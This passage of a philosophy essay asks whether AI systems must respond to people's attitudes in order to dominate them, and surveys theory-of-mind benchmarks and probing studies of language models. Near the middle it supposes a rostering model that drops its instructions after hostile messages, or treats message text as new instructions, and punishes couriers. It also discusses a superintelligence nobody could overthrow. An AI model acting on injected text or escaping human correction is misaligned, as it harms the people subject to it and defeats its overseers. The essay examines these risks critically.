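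She also has only two choices about her complaint, to make it or not. She could instead make it more or less strongly, and this can change who holds back. Daymude and colleagues compare a uniform penalty with one that grows in proportion to the offence. I applied their formulas to an authority that tolerates no dissent, observes even the mildest with a probability of at least 0.2 and sets the severity of punishment at 1, and to people whose boldness is 1.2. Dissent is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Under a uniform penalty, people who want to express dissent above 0.5 speak their minds, and more moderate people stay silent. Under a proportional penalty, the moderates speak freely too, but anyone who wants to go beyond 0.625 stops there.

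The model's most serious limitation is that the courier decides only once and the software never changes. Daymude and colleagues also simulate an authority that adjusts its tolerance, surveillance and severity by small random steps and keeps a change if it lowers the combined total of dissent and punishment. In one run with 100,000 people, the authority at first became more tolerant, because punishing nearly everyone would have made that total too high, and by about round 250 it allowed all dissent. Then it gradually lowered its tolerance while increasing surveillance and severity. People reduced their dissent a little at a time to stay within the limit, and by round 5,000 almost no dissent remained. In populations that were bold enough and had a moderate wish to dissent, the authority almost never reached such a policy and ended up tolerating nearly everything.

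These simulations use assumed costs and do not show how any real government or firm will behave. But they suggest that the courier's s should depend on what the other couriers do. A firm that needs riders on a Friday evening can't give bad shifts to everyone who complains, so s might fall if most couriers complained. If most keep quiet, the firm can easily penalise the few who still complain.

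## Whether an AI must respond to individuals in order to dominate them

When a firm's software assigns bad shifts at random, a courier gains nothing by keeping quiet, but a bad month can still cost her 200 euros. If domination requires responsiveness, the software does not dominate her, but if power is enough, someone may dominate her even though nobody is paying attention to her. Deciding between these views requires an account of what a dominator is and some cases in which a party has power over people without responding to them.

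### What Pettit requires of a dominator

In his 2026 paper, Pettit calls something an agent if it can reliably achieve a goal across varying circumstances, guided by its representations of its surroundings. It need not always succeed, or have feelings or a body. Pettit wants the definition to cover councils and states as well as people. All his examples are people or groups of people, but the definition does not obviously exclude software. A program that uses a map and a staff list to get parcels delivered on time despite traffic jams and sick drivers plausibly counts as an agent. A program that only picks names at random does not, because no representation guides its choices.

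Pettit then separates agents by how they get their plans. A plan-making agent can work out what to do in an open range of situations. His example is a local council that does whatever seems best to reduce dangers on the roads, in the schools and on the beach. A plan-taking agent has a ready plan for each of a limited number of situations and only has to recognise which one has arisen. His example is the lifeguards the council hires, who know what to do if a current carries a swimmer out to sea or if someone gets cramp in deep water.

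Either kind can dominate. The council would dominate the residents of one neighbourhood if it could discriminate against them, and the lifeguards would dominate bathers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. By this standard, the courier software that penalises complaints is a plan-taker that follows a single unpleasant plan. If a firm told a language model to keep its riders reliable and let it decide how, the model would be closer to the council.

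A plan-taker can do only what its plans provide for, and Pettit uses this well to answer an objection from Kolodny. Kolodny argues that if the people together can check their government, they must also be strong enough to dominate each citizen. Pettit replies that the people have plans for electing representatives and for challenging officials in court, but no plan for picking on one person. He compares them to drivers, who together avoid collisions by following the rules of the road. It doesn't follow that drivers can together attack cyclists, because the rules give them no plan for that.

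### Knowing one's own power

Pettit also requires a dominator to know that it has the power to interfere. Kolodny thinks ignorance offers weak protection, since it is hardly an external constraint and the agent will probably discover its power. Pettit agrees that discovery is probable, but he thinks this shows only that domination is likely to begin.

Whether an AI must understand people's attitudes to know that it can interfere with them depends on the kind of interference. Suppose a machine controls a dam and can cut off the water to a valley. To know that it can remove the farmers' option of growing crops, it needs to know that there are farms in the valley and that crops need water, but not what any farmer thinks. Replacing an option takes slightly more knowledge, because Pettit says it typically involves raising the probability of a consequence the person would mind. The machine must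 then know roughly what people mind. It is enough to know that people mind losing money, and a designer could write that into the program without giving it any way to tell one person's wishes from another's.

Deceiving or threatening people requires more understanding of them than removing or replacing their options does. To mislead people at will, a party must have some idea of what they already believe and what they would find credible. Someone who threatens on purpose expects the other person to understand the threat and take it seriously. A machine with no theory of mind might therefore know that it can remove or replace options, but it could hardly know that it can deceive. Since one way of interfering at will is enough for domination, Pettit's awareness condition does not require a dominator to infer anyone's attitudes.

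It is less clear what would count as awareness in software. A firm that connects a language model to its rostering system normally gives the model a written description of what the system can do, and the model can then generate a statement that it can move a courier to worse shifts. Philosophers disagree about whether a model knows such things in the way a manager does. If we extend Pettit's condition to this case, which he does not discuss, it seems to require only that the information is available to guide what the model does.

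### Power without an audience

A storm can close a road or keep a whole town indoors, removing options as effectively as a tyrant does. Republican theorists do not count it as a dominator because it intends nothing. Sparks and Jayaram (2022) explain in *Rule by Automation* that the intention requirement is meant to separate domination from the effects of nature and chance. Nobody has reason to praise a storm or watch what they say in front of it. People have often sacrificed to storm gods, but only because they believed that somebody was sending the weather and might be persuaded to stop.

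The software that assigns shifts at random has no interest in the courier. But the managers who installed it know what a month of bad shifts does to her income, and they could switch at any time to a system that punishes complaints, so they hold the power over her. Unlike the door-keeper who tossed a coin each morning and could have chosen to stop, the program cannot stop drawing lots. The courier has no reason to be careful about what she types into it, though she may have reason to be pleasant to a manager who could take her name out of the draw.

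In the late eighteenth century, Jeremy Bentham designed a prison, the Panopticon, as a ring of cells around a central tower. Light from outside would make each prisoner visible from the tower, while blinds would stop the prisoners from seeing whether anybody was in it. Michel Foucault, who made the plan famous in *Discipline and Punish* (1975), argued that prisoners who may be watched at any moment, and can never check, start to supervise themselves, so the tower controls them even when it is empty.

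If the guard has gone home for the night, the prison's governor still has power over the prisoners, and they have good reason to behave, because he could send someone up the stairs at any time. Suppose instead that the whole staff has fled for good, and the prisoners, who don't know this, go on whispering. Locked doors still confine them, but nobody can punish them for what they say. Someone might take over the prison next month, but that person does not dominate them yet. The prisoners are censoring themselves even though nobody dominates them, at least as far as their speech is concerned.

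Suppose a slave-owner lives in a distant city and has never visited his plantation. Twice a year he reads the accounts, and when sugar prices fall he sells some of the people he owns, taking names from the top of an alphabetical list. He opens no letters from the estate. The people there have every reason to be careful around the overseer, who reacts to what he hears, but they can neither provoke the owner nor win him over. It would be very strange to deny that the owner is their master.

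People living on an estate might even prefer an owner they could flatter. Sparks and Jayaram make a related point about human officials, who can feel the force of blame and resentment, which gives the people whose cases they decide some power over them. They suggest that people may partly secure non-domination by making vulnerability mutual rather than escaping it altogether. An owner who never hears from the people on his estate isn't vulnerable to any of them. They have no reason to flatter him, but they also have no way to shame him.

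### Pets, and creatures of God

The best-known argument that an AI could dominate people concerns a machine that treats them well. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Sparrow (2023) imagines a superintelligence, a machine that greatly outperforms people in almost every field, whose designers have managed to make it friendly. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, had remarked in 1970 that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Sparrow replies that even a kind owner's pet is free to roam the house only as long as the owner allows it.

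He relies on the machine's capacity alone. The machine could harm people if it wanted to, and they could not stop it. Asking them what they want before acting would not help enough, because the final check on a government is that its citizens can overthrow it, and nobody could overthrow this machine.

Sparrow adds that people would have a strong incentive to pander to the machine. Just as dogs and cats try to please their owners to get fed, people would try to please the machine to reduce the chance of it turning against them. For pandering to work, the machine must not only be able to interfere with people but also notice the pandering and be more likely to spare those who do it. If its goodwill did not depend on anything people said, their efforts to please it would be wasted, but it would still dominate them by Sparrow's definition.

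People might pander to the machine anyway because they could not be sure what influenced it. The courier who wrongly suspects her firm of punishing complaints is in a similar position. Sparrow calls living in this state "a sure sign of domination," but it is better evidence of what people believe about the machine. He can treat feeling dominated and being dominated as nearly the same because he takes the eyeball test to show whether people feel dominated, and he assumes that their feelings are usually accurate. That assumption may be reasonable in an office, but it is much riskier with a machine whose workings nobody understands.

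In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) tests Sparrow's argument by applying it to God. He borrows the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Swinburne thinks perfect goodness follows from these qualities, because such a being would know which action was best and nothing irrational could distract it. This God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow God or look God in the eye as an equal. So if Sparrow is right about the machine, people who value their freedom should also hope that God does not exist.

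Luck thinks anyone who wants God to exist should give up the idea that people ought to want as much freedom as possible. He imagines two futures in which humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten it. In one, its friendly machine cannot act against human interests, and the aliens die. In the other, the machine can, and it prevents the attack. Luck thinks the second future is better, although the machine dominates people there. He also cites the political philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some dominating power over their children because bringing them up without it would deprive them of too much care and intimacy.

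This bears on whether domination is always bad, not on Sparrow's claim about what domination is, which Luck largely accepts. Luck's example of God is also relevant to whether a dominator must react to people, though he does not pursue this. An all-knowing God would be perfectly able to notice people's attitudes. People could not hide anything from such a God by staying silent, and flattery would presumably not sway one that was perfectly good. Luck also leaves open the possibility that God has never intervened in the world and never will. By Sparrow's standard, that God would still dominate everyone, despite understanding them all and never reacting to them.

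The table compares the cases. It shows the reasons that a person would have who knew all the facts.

| Case | Who can interfere at will | Reason to stay silent | Reason to flatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | Nobody | None | None |
| Random courier software | The firm | None in front of the software | Only towards managers |
| Watchtower, guard away for the night | The governor | Yes, since a guard may return | Only towards the governor |
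| Watchtower, prison abandoned | Nobody | None, though the prisoners think there is | None |
| Distant slave-owner | The owner | None in front of the owner | None |
| Friendly superintelligence | The machine | Only if it reacts to what people say | Only if praise can move it |
| Perfectly good God | God | None, since silence hides nothing | None |

### Is the capacity to interfere enough?

Pettit and Sparrow both think that a benevolent power can still dominate people. So does Rost (2026), who considers a superintelligence that governs within fixed limits in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. He argues that even if it were perfectly benevolent, it would be a source of domination unless citizens could effectively contest and constrain what it did. His main worry is that they would need to recognise when it was interfering arbitrarily, and could not do so if its reasoning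 were far beyond theirs. He is therefore concerned with how well people understand the machine, and his conclusion holds regardless of how well it understands them.

The slave-owner example supports this view, but it is an easy case because he could start opening his letters. Pettit's discussion of the state provides a harder case. He distinguishes three powers that would make a state dominate its citizens: the power to confine them within its borders, to treat like cases differently, and to choose at its own discretion which laws to impose on everyone. He says a state with only the third power would still dominate people, even though it could not treat a critic worse than a supporter and could not close one tavern without closing every tavern in the country.

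If Pettit is right, a dominator need not be able to single anyone out. Strategic responsiveness includes that ability, so it would not be a necessary part of domination. Anyone who still held that it was would have to say that a despot who governs only by general decrees dominates nobody. Republicans who see the Stamp Act as domination are unlikely to agree, since it taxed the American colonies through general legislation.

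However, if responsiveness does not matter, as the capacity view holds, only agency and awareness distinguish a dominator from a storm. Republicans must then explain how much agency is enough, and the answer is far from obvious for many existing computer systems.

### Hazards and tools

Some philosophers would say that a system without a will is either a hazard, like bad weather, or a tool that somebody else uses to dominate people. Sparks and Jayaram come close to the first view. They discuss systems that replace officials' discretion, such as cameras that issue traffic fines and programs that decide on bail, and argue that republicans should welcome many of them. A police officer who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion" has a lot of room to act on his own will, even if citizens had an equal say in adopting the standard. An automated system has no will to impose, and they add that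 nobody's fate could depend on its mood or on having shown it enough deference.

The remark about deference comes closest to making responsiveness a condition of domination. But it shows only that people would have no reason to flatter the system, and the people on the distant owner's plantation had no reason to flatter him either. The argument therefore has to rest on the AI's lack of a will. Sparks and Jayaram allow that people could properly blame a highly advanced AI that had something equivalent to a will, though in 2022 they thought this a remote possibility. If people could blame such a system because it had a will, it is hard to see why it could not also dominate them.

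They also consider the objection that automated systems merely carry out the will of whoever designs them. They agree that a bank's loan algorithm carries out the bankers' will when customers have no say in the rules and cannot contest the result. They think a public system could avoid this if the people's representatives adopted it, citizens could contest its decisions, and it gave weight only to factors that everyone could accept.

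Even the bank's customers may gain something from the algorithm. Sparks and Jayaram quote Lovett, who says that when a powerful group starts to govern by public rules, members of the weaker group can make plans, and if they follow the rules they "need not go out of their way to curry favor." He counts this as a reduction of domination. The powerful group still writes the rules, so domination does not end, but the example suggests that making a power less responsive to attitude can reduce it.

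In *Freedom in the Digital Age*, the philosopher of technology Maas (2025) develops the view that the AI system is a tool. She distinguishes the people who shape the system by developing or deploying it from those it affects. In healthcare and public administration, the first group decides a great deal about the lives of the second and rarely has to answer for it. Openness alone would not change this, since a dictator can be open about how he intends to rule. She says that when she describes the technology as dominating someone, this is shorthand for what people do with it.

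Maas's usage isn't entirely consistent. The abstract of *Making Sense of Digital Domination* (Maas 2025) describes domination as a relation between the AI and the person subject to it. In a footnote to the thesis, she says we can think of an algorithmic system as an agent, unlike a tree or a mountain, because it changes state depending on whom it interacts with. These passages fit more easily with the view that the system is more than a tool its owner uses to dominate people.

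For most software in use, the shorthand reading seems right. The firm that runs the random courier system can respond to people even if its software cannot. It might record every complaint and read them all when contracts come up for renewal. In that case, a courier who knew the shifts were random would still be wrong to feel safe.

The tool view fits less well when a system makes plans that nobody at the firm chose or expected. If the managers can still overrule the system, they keep their power over the couriers, though they may be neglecting to use it. If nobody can overrule it, the managers' will no longer decides what happens, and the system is in the position of Sparrow's machine. A firm could move gradually from the first situation to the second, for instance by dismissing the staff who know how to draw up a roster.

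### Steering people by what they do

Maas's footnote suggests a middle position, on which a system must at least respond to what people do in order to dominate them. Some of Pettit's wording supports this. He writes in one passage that a group dominates if it can use interference to control for how someone exercises their basic liberties. Control, in his sense, is guided by representations. A party that controls for how people speak must therefore be able to register what they say and act on it, though it need not know why they say it.

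His more familiar formula is broader, since it requires only the power to interfere in a choice at will. Suppose the machine at the dam has no sensors in the valley and cannot tell whether the farmers are planting, protesting or asleep. It can't steer them towards anything because it wouldn't know whether they had complied, but it can ruin any harvest whenever its plans for the reservoir change. It therefore dominates them under the broader formula, provided it is an agent and knows what cutting off the water would do, but it may not under the narrower wording.

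The broader formula seems the better guide. The farmers have to live with their crops depending on the machine's decisions, with or without sensors. Sensors would let the machine use that power to make them do things, giving them reason to obey, and to keep quiet if it penalised complaints. Responding to conduct therefore matters a great deal to what domination is like, even if domination can exist without it.

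A party that punishes only open complaints leaves people free to grumble in private, choose their friends and dislike it. If it also judges their loyalty from their tone or company, it gains power over those choices too, and speaking and associating are among the basic liberties on Pettit's list. On this view, reading people's attitudes deepens domination because it makes more of their choices depend on the dominator's will.

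Systems can also treat people differently for reasons other than their conduct or attitudes. The Dutch authorities used a system to help decide who should receive childcare benefits. As Maas recounts, biased training data made it more likely to flag people without Dutch nationality as fraud risks. Silence or praise would not have changed anyone's nationality, so people had nothing to gain by censoring themselves in front of the system. Yet it would count as responsive under a test that only checked whether a system told people apart.

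### Whether a machine can rank above a person

Kolodny accepts that an artificial will may dominate people in the republican sense, but he denies that anyone can be its inferior. Pettit quotes him as saying that comparisons of equality or inferiority make little sense with "a collective or artificial person," where an artificial person is a body such as a state or company. Sparks and Jayaram cite Kolodny's earlier work for the same conclusion about automated systems. They count it in favour of automation, because replacing an official with a machine removes someone who might have been the public's superior.

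People subject to an AI's decisions may still be subordinate to the people behind it. Kolodny observes that the state, "when the robes and badges are stripped away," is other people, and citizens can be subordinate to those people even though they cannot be subordinate to the state itself. The same reasoning applies to a firm's software, so a courier who is polite to it may be subordinate to the managers whose decisions it carries out.

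Kolodny's account has an odd result if no managers remain. He treats displays of fear or gratitude as a form of submission even when they are insincere, so a courier who thanks her manager in the hope of better shifts submits to him. If she sends the same message for the same reason to a system that runs without human supervision, then on his account she is subordinate to nobody. Kolodny could reply that her message is prudent and perhaps humiliating, but does not involve a relation between persons. Pettit would say that, if the system is an agent, she is in its power whether or not she sends the message, which is only her response to that power.

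### Systems that do not respond and systems that cannot

On the capacity view, domination depends on what a party could do. The slave-owner ignores letters but could read them, while the random program can only ignore complaints. A language model is harder to place, because changing a sentence in its instructions can change how it treats people. The following applies these philosophers' terms to language models, which none of them discusses.

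Suppose a firm wants a rostering system that takes no account of couriers' opinions. It could buy software that cannot process messages. This system cannot respond to opinions, in the same sense that Pettit's drivers cannot attack cyclists. It has no plan for responding, and the firm would need a different program to get one.

The firm could also use a language model that can read messages but has no access to where they are stored, so it lacks the means to respond. The model might gain that access, but for Pettit this is only the possibility that it will come to have a power. A manager who can grant the access in five minutes already has the power to have opinions punished.

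Or the firm could give the model the messages, since some of them contain requests for time off, and instruct it to ignore any opinions they express. This model has access to the opinions and controls the shifts. Only the instruction stops it from using those opinions when it assigns shifts, and the question is what would happen if the instruction failed.

Pettit's test is whether the party would interfere if it came to want to. This is clear for a human master, who might have a change of heart. The model would most likely change because somebody else edited its instructions. If so, the interference depends on the editor's will, and the editor dominates the couriers, using the model as a tool.

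But the model might also stop following its instructions without anybody editing them, perhaps after a long series of hostile messages, or because it treats text in one message as a new instruction. In that case the instruction was no more of a check than the kindly master's good intentions. Keeping the messages away from the model would be safer, because that does not depend on the model's obedience. But it would protect the couriers properly only if something such as a law or an agreement with their union stopped the manager from restoring access whenever he liked.

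Developers could also try to train a model so thoroughly that no instruction would make it punish people for their opinions. Sparrow discusses a similar machine, designed so that it cannot want to act against people, and doubts that it would still be an agent. Luck replies that most people cannot want to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents. If he is right, a model could understand a courier's resentment, be unable to hold it against her, and still be an agent that could cut her shifts on other grounds whenever it saw fit.

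Such a model would provide a clear test that human masters cannot, because it would have power over people but could not react to their opinions. The courier would have no reason to hide her opinions from it, but it would still decide whether she got shifts. Republicans should conclude that it dominates her, and that domination does not require reacting to people's opinions. Identifying such a model would be difficult. Testers can show that a model ignored opinions under every instruction they tried, but a firm may write an untested instruction that makes it react to opinions.

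## Tests of theory of mind in language models

Tests of theory of mind measure whether a model can infer what a person believes, wants or feels. This is one of the four abilities behind strategic responsiveness, and the tests measure none of the other three. A rostering model, for example, can penalise a courier for resentment only if it can detect resentment in what she writes. But a model could pass all of these tests without controlling anyone's shifts or ever treating two people differently.

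### The false-belief task

Psychologists developed the false-belief task in the 1980s to find out when children understand that other people can be wrong. The child hears about someone who is mistaken about something the child knows, and has to say what that person believes or will do.

Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave language models stories of this kind. In one, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate." Sam, who has never seen the bag before, reads the label without looking inside. The model then completes two sentences. The first is about what Sam sees when she opens the bag, and the right word is "popcorn." The second is about what she tells a friend she has found, before opening it, and the right word is "chocolate." A model that considered only what was in the bag would answer "popcorn" both times.

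In the other classic version, something is moved while someone is away. For example, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark then moves the cat to a box. The respondent knows that the cat is in the box but should predict that John will look in the basket.

### Eight small changes

Kosinski first circulated his results in February 2023, under the title *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. He argued that a model could develop this ability without anyone building it in. Human writing is full of people who hold different beliefs, so a program that learns to predict it would do better if it could keep track of those beliefs. GPT-3.5, then one of OpenAI's most capable models, solved about 90 percent of his original tasks, and he compared its performance to that of nine-year-old children.

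In the same month, Ullman's *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 on four altered versions of the story about the bag and four of the story about the cat. In each version, the character GPT-3.5 was asked about had no reason to hold the false belief, but the model attributed it to them anyway.

| Change to the story | Sensible answer | GPT-3.5's answer and its probability |
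|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | Chocolate, 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Anything but a confident "chocolate" | Chocolate, 98% |
| A friend she trusts has told her what is in the bag | Popcorn | Chocolate, 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | Chocolate, 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | The new place | The old place, 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, and John looks around the room | The new place | The old place, 97% |
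| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | The new place | The old place, 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | The new place | The old place, 99% |

The wording of the question also mattered. When the bag was transparent and the model had to complete a sentence about what Sam loves eating, it favoured popcorn over chocolate by 58 percent to 36. Ullman had reported a failure here too in an earlier draft, but as far as he could tell, an accidental double space in his prompt had tipped the answer to chocolate.

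Ullman thinks a few failures like these should count for more than a high average. He compares the model to a machine that gets a hundred problems like 5 × 5 right but fails completely on 213 × 261. The machine has probably memorised the easy answers, so we wouldn't say it can multiply with 99 percent accuracy.

Kosinski revised his test after comments from reviewers, and the revised test has 40 tasks, 20 of each type. Each task has eight versions of a story. One contains the false belief. Three are controls in which the character's belief is true, for instance because Sam looks into the bag before reading the label. The other four are the same stories with popcorn and chocolate, or box and basket, swapped. Each version comes with two sentences to complete, and a model solves a task only if it gets all sixteen right, so a model that always assumed the character was mistaken would fail.

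Kosinski gave the test to eleven models. The small and older ones solved none of the tasks. GPT-3.5, which he calls GPT-3-davinci-003, solved 20 percent, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75 percent. Six-year-olds did about as well in a meta-analysis of 178 studies, although researchers usually score children less strictly. GPT-4 solved 90 percent of the bag tasks and 60 percent of the moved-object tasks.

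GPT-3.5 solved 60 percent of the revised tasks before Kosinski added the controls, but only 20 percent once it also had to recognise when a character was right. I think this settles the dispute over GPT-3.5 in Ullman's favour. GPT-4's results are harder to explain as a habit of assuming that characters are wrong, because its score fell only from 95 to 75 percent when Kosinski revised the items and added the controls.

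Kosinski also replied to Ullman that a handful of failures on two stories does not show how often a model fails, and that a model might fail the transparent-bag story because it does not understand transparency. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, found some support for the second point. They altered the transparent-container story step by step and concluded that models often go wrong because they miss the inference that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. But missing that inference can't explain why GPT-3.5 failed when Sam had filled the bag herself, or when the question was about the man who had moved the cat.

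### A comparison with people

Neither Kosinski nor Ullman gave their stories to people. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) tested both people and models, with 1,907 human participants across all its experiments. The main comparison used five tests, covering false beliefs, irony, hints, stories about complicated motives, and faux pas. About fifty people took each test, and GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B each took every test fifteen times in separate chats. For the four tests that were already public, the researchers also wrote new items with the same logic, in case the old ones were in the models' training data.

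Strachan and colleagues found that both people and models got nearly everything right on false beliefs, and that GPT-4 did better than people on irony, hints and the complicated stories. When they tried alterations like Ullman's, the GPT models did poorly, as Ullman would have predicted, but a separate group of 757 people also failed on half of the alterations. This weakens Ullman's assumption that anyone with a theory of mind would find the changes trivial, though it does not show that people and models fail for the same reason.

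The faux pas test is the most informative of the five about attitudes, because it asks about hurt feelings. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible. The respondent has to recognise that Lisa said something she shouldn't have, and that she didn't know the curtains were new. GPT-4 recognised that Jill would be hurt, but when the researchers asked whether Lisa knew, it usually answered that it couldn't tell from the story, which was scored as wrong. When they asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every story right. Strachan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's measures against unfounded claims had made the model reluctant to commit itself. Such a model might refuse to speculate if a manager asked whether a courier was resentful, but might answer if he asked whether the courier was more likely to be resentful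 or not.

LLaMA2-70B failed in a different way. It beat people on the faux pas test, with a perfect score in all but one run. But the correct answer to the question of whether the speaker knew is always "no," so the researchers wrote variants in which the speaker probably did know, or in which nothing in the story suggested either answer. People and GPT-4 changed their answers accordingly. LLaMA2-70B answered both variants in much the same way, and in every story it reported that somebody had said something offensive. Its high score came only from a bias towards answering that the speaker didn't know and that somebody had caused offence, which the original test could not detect.

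### Models of 2025 and 2026

Newer models have largely mastered the classic false-belief task. In a study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers ran 1,350 trials of a version that Birch and Bloom had used with people in 2007. Respondents estimate the probability that a character will look in each of several containers for an object. The task measures the curse of knowledge, the tendency for people's own knowledge to influence their estimates of what others believe. GPT-5 put about 100 percent on the container that matched the character's belief and nothing on the object's true location, at all three levels of reasoning effort tested. The older GPT-4o was erratic, putting only 43 percent on the right container in one condition and about 77 percent in others.

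Scores vary more on broader tests. *OmniToM* (2026), a benchmark built around explicit models of characters' beliefs, gives results for seven kinds of test. GPT-5's scores range from about 73 to 91 out of 100, those of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from about 79 to 96, and those of the small Llama 3.1 8B from 55 to 75. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) summarises a study by Trott and colleagues (2026) of 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Larger models were more sensitive to what a character could be expected to know, but the statistics of language did not fully explain how people respond.

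*To Think or Not To Think, that is The Question* (2026) reports that the newer reasoning models, which are trained to write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, generally do not outperform comparable models without this training on tests of theory of mind. DeepSeek-R1, for example, did no better overall than DeepSeek-V3. Pushing OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason for longer lowered their scores, while limiting the length of the reasoning helped. The format of the questions may be part of the problem. On Hi-ToM, a benchmark about nested beliefs such as what Anne thinks Bob thinks, DeepSeek-R1 did much better without the multiple-choice options.

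### From a belief to what someone will do

A landlord who works out that a tenant is unhappy has gained little if he can't also guess that the tenant will complain. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested these two steps separately. They had language models generate 3,600 two-sentence stories and kept the 1,147 that three human annotators accepted on every point. In a typical story, a can of crisps has gone mouldy inside, and Mary takes it off the supermarket shelf and heads for the till. Unlike most earlier stories, it does not state what Mary sees or thinks. Three questions follow:

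- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
- She paid for them. Was that reasonable?

The first question asks for a mental state, the second for a prediction and the third for a judgement. All three can be answered from the fact that she doesn't know about the mould. Guessing would give 50 percent on each. Gu and colleagues tested 21 models, and these six show the range among the stronger ones:

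| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| o1 | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

The gap remained in GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. It was 34 points between awareness and behaviour, and 58 between awareness and judgement. The gap had not narrowed steadily either, since the earlier o1-preview did much better than GPT-5 on behaviour and judgement. Developers have since released several stronger generations of models, and GPT-5's score is a poor guide to how those would do.

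A typical error involves a story in which a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox that the reader knows contains a venomous snake. A neighbour who didn't know about the snake would probably offer to help, but GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. When Gu and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o treated the neighbour as having information that only the reader had, writing that the neighbour would put safety first "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake.

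Reminding a model of its own answer to the awareness question helped much more than asking it to think step by step. With the reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 67.0 to 96.9 percent on behaviour and from 24.9 to 84.1 percent on judgement. GPT-4o reached 82.8 percent on behaviour but only 42.2 percent on judgement. These models could evidently make much of the inference, but they often failed to use what they had inferred unless reminded of it. An operator could easily supply the reminder by asking a model what a courier knows, pasting in the answer, and then asking what she will do.

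I would trust the behaviour scores more than the judgement scores, because the behaviour question is a choice between two actions and a habit of saying "no" does not affect it. Every story in SimpleToM is about someone who lacks the key information, so the right answer is always "no" to the first question and "reasonable" to the third. A model with a mild tendency to answer in the negative would do well on the first and badly on the third without reasoning about Mary. This can't be the whole explanation, because a reminder about awareness raised Claude's judgement score so much. But LLaMA2-70B's result on the faux pas test shows how much such a tendency can change a score.

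In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested how far researchers can close the gap in three smaller open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-oss-20B. Without help, Llama answered 99.4 percent of SimpleToM's awareness questions correctly but only 28.9 percent of its behaviour questions. A reminder raised the behaviour score to 63.2 percent. The score rose to 69.7 percent when the researchers also briefly trained the model on an answered question from the same family of stories. They undid this training before the next story.

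Putting the answered question in the prompt, with no extra training, also raised Llama's behaviour score, to 66.0 percent, but lowered its judgement score from 26.2 to 14.0 percent. Worked examples raised Llama's overall score on DynToM, a benchmark in which characters' mental states change over time, from 19.7 to only 32.6 percent. On the OpenToM benchmark, the gap between recognising a mental state and applying it was under 9 points for all three models, mainly because they did badly at both.

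The same model can get very different scores on the same test. Gu and colleagues measured Llama 3.1 8B at 88.1 percent on awareness, 38.5 on behaviour and 54.6 on judgement, while Saxena and colleagues measured it at 99.4, 28.9 and 26.2. Both groups found a large gap between awareness and behaviour, but their judgement scores differ by 28 points, which is a reason not to read much into any single score for a small model.

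### Looking inside the model

A model's answers cannot show whether it tracks what a character believes or finds the right word some other way, so some researchers examine its internal activity. As a language model processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each stage. Researchers give the model many stories, record the activations, and label each story with, say, whether the character's belief is true or false. They then train a probe, a small statistical model, to predict the label from the activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results, and gives one answer if the total is above a threshold and the other if it is below. If the probe also works on stories it was not trained on, the activations contain information about the label in a form that is easy to read.

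According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on the attention heads of two fairly small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information from one word in a text to another. The probes could recover both what the protagonist believed and what was true in the world as the reader knew it. In the story about the cat, this would mean that the model represented "John thinks it is in the basket" separately from "it is in the box."

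A successful probe shows only that the information is there. The model might never use it, just as a library may own a book that nobody borrows. To find out, researchers intervene. They take the direction that the probe has found, which is the list of its weights, and push the activations along it while the model is working:

new activations = old activations + strength × probe direction.

Then they check whether the model's answers change. Zhu and colleagues found that the answers did change, including on theory-of-mind tasks other than the one they had used to train the probe. This is good evidence that the models use the information when they answer, though it does not show exactly what the information is. The direction might stand for something simpler than a belief, such as a character being out of the room, which usually goes along with a false belief. The effect on other tasks makes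 a very narrow cue less likely. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes other work that found belief representations to be more reliable in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions.

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* found that the models studied use a single slot for both the true answer and the character's answer, and that the separation between them depends on how the model routes information over that slot. Beliefs about other people's beliefs use the same slot. This seems compatible with Zhu's results, since attention heads do much of the routing in a model.

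Both studies used stories, and a probe trained on fictional characters does not show whether a model keeps a similar record of what its own user believes.

### What a high score supports

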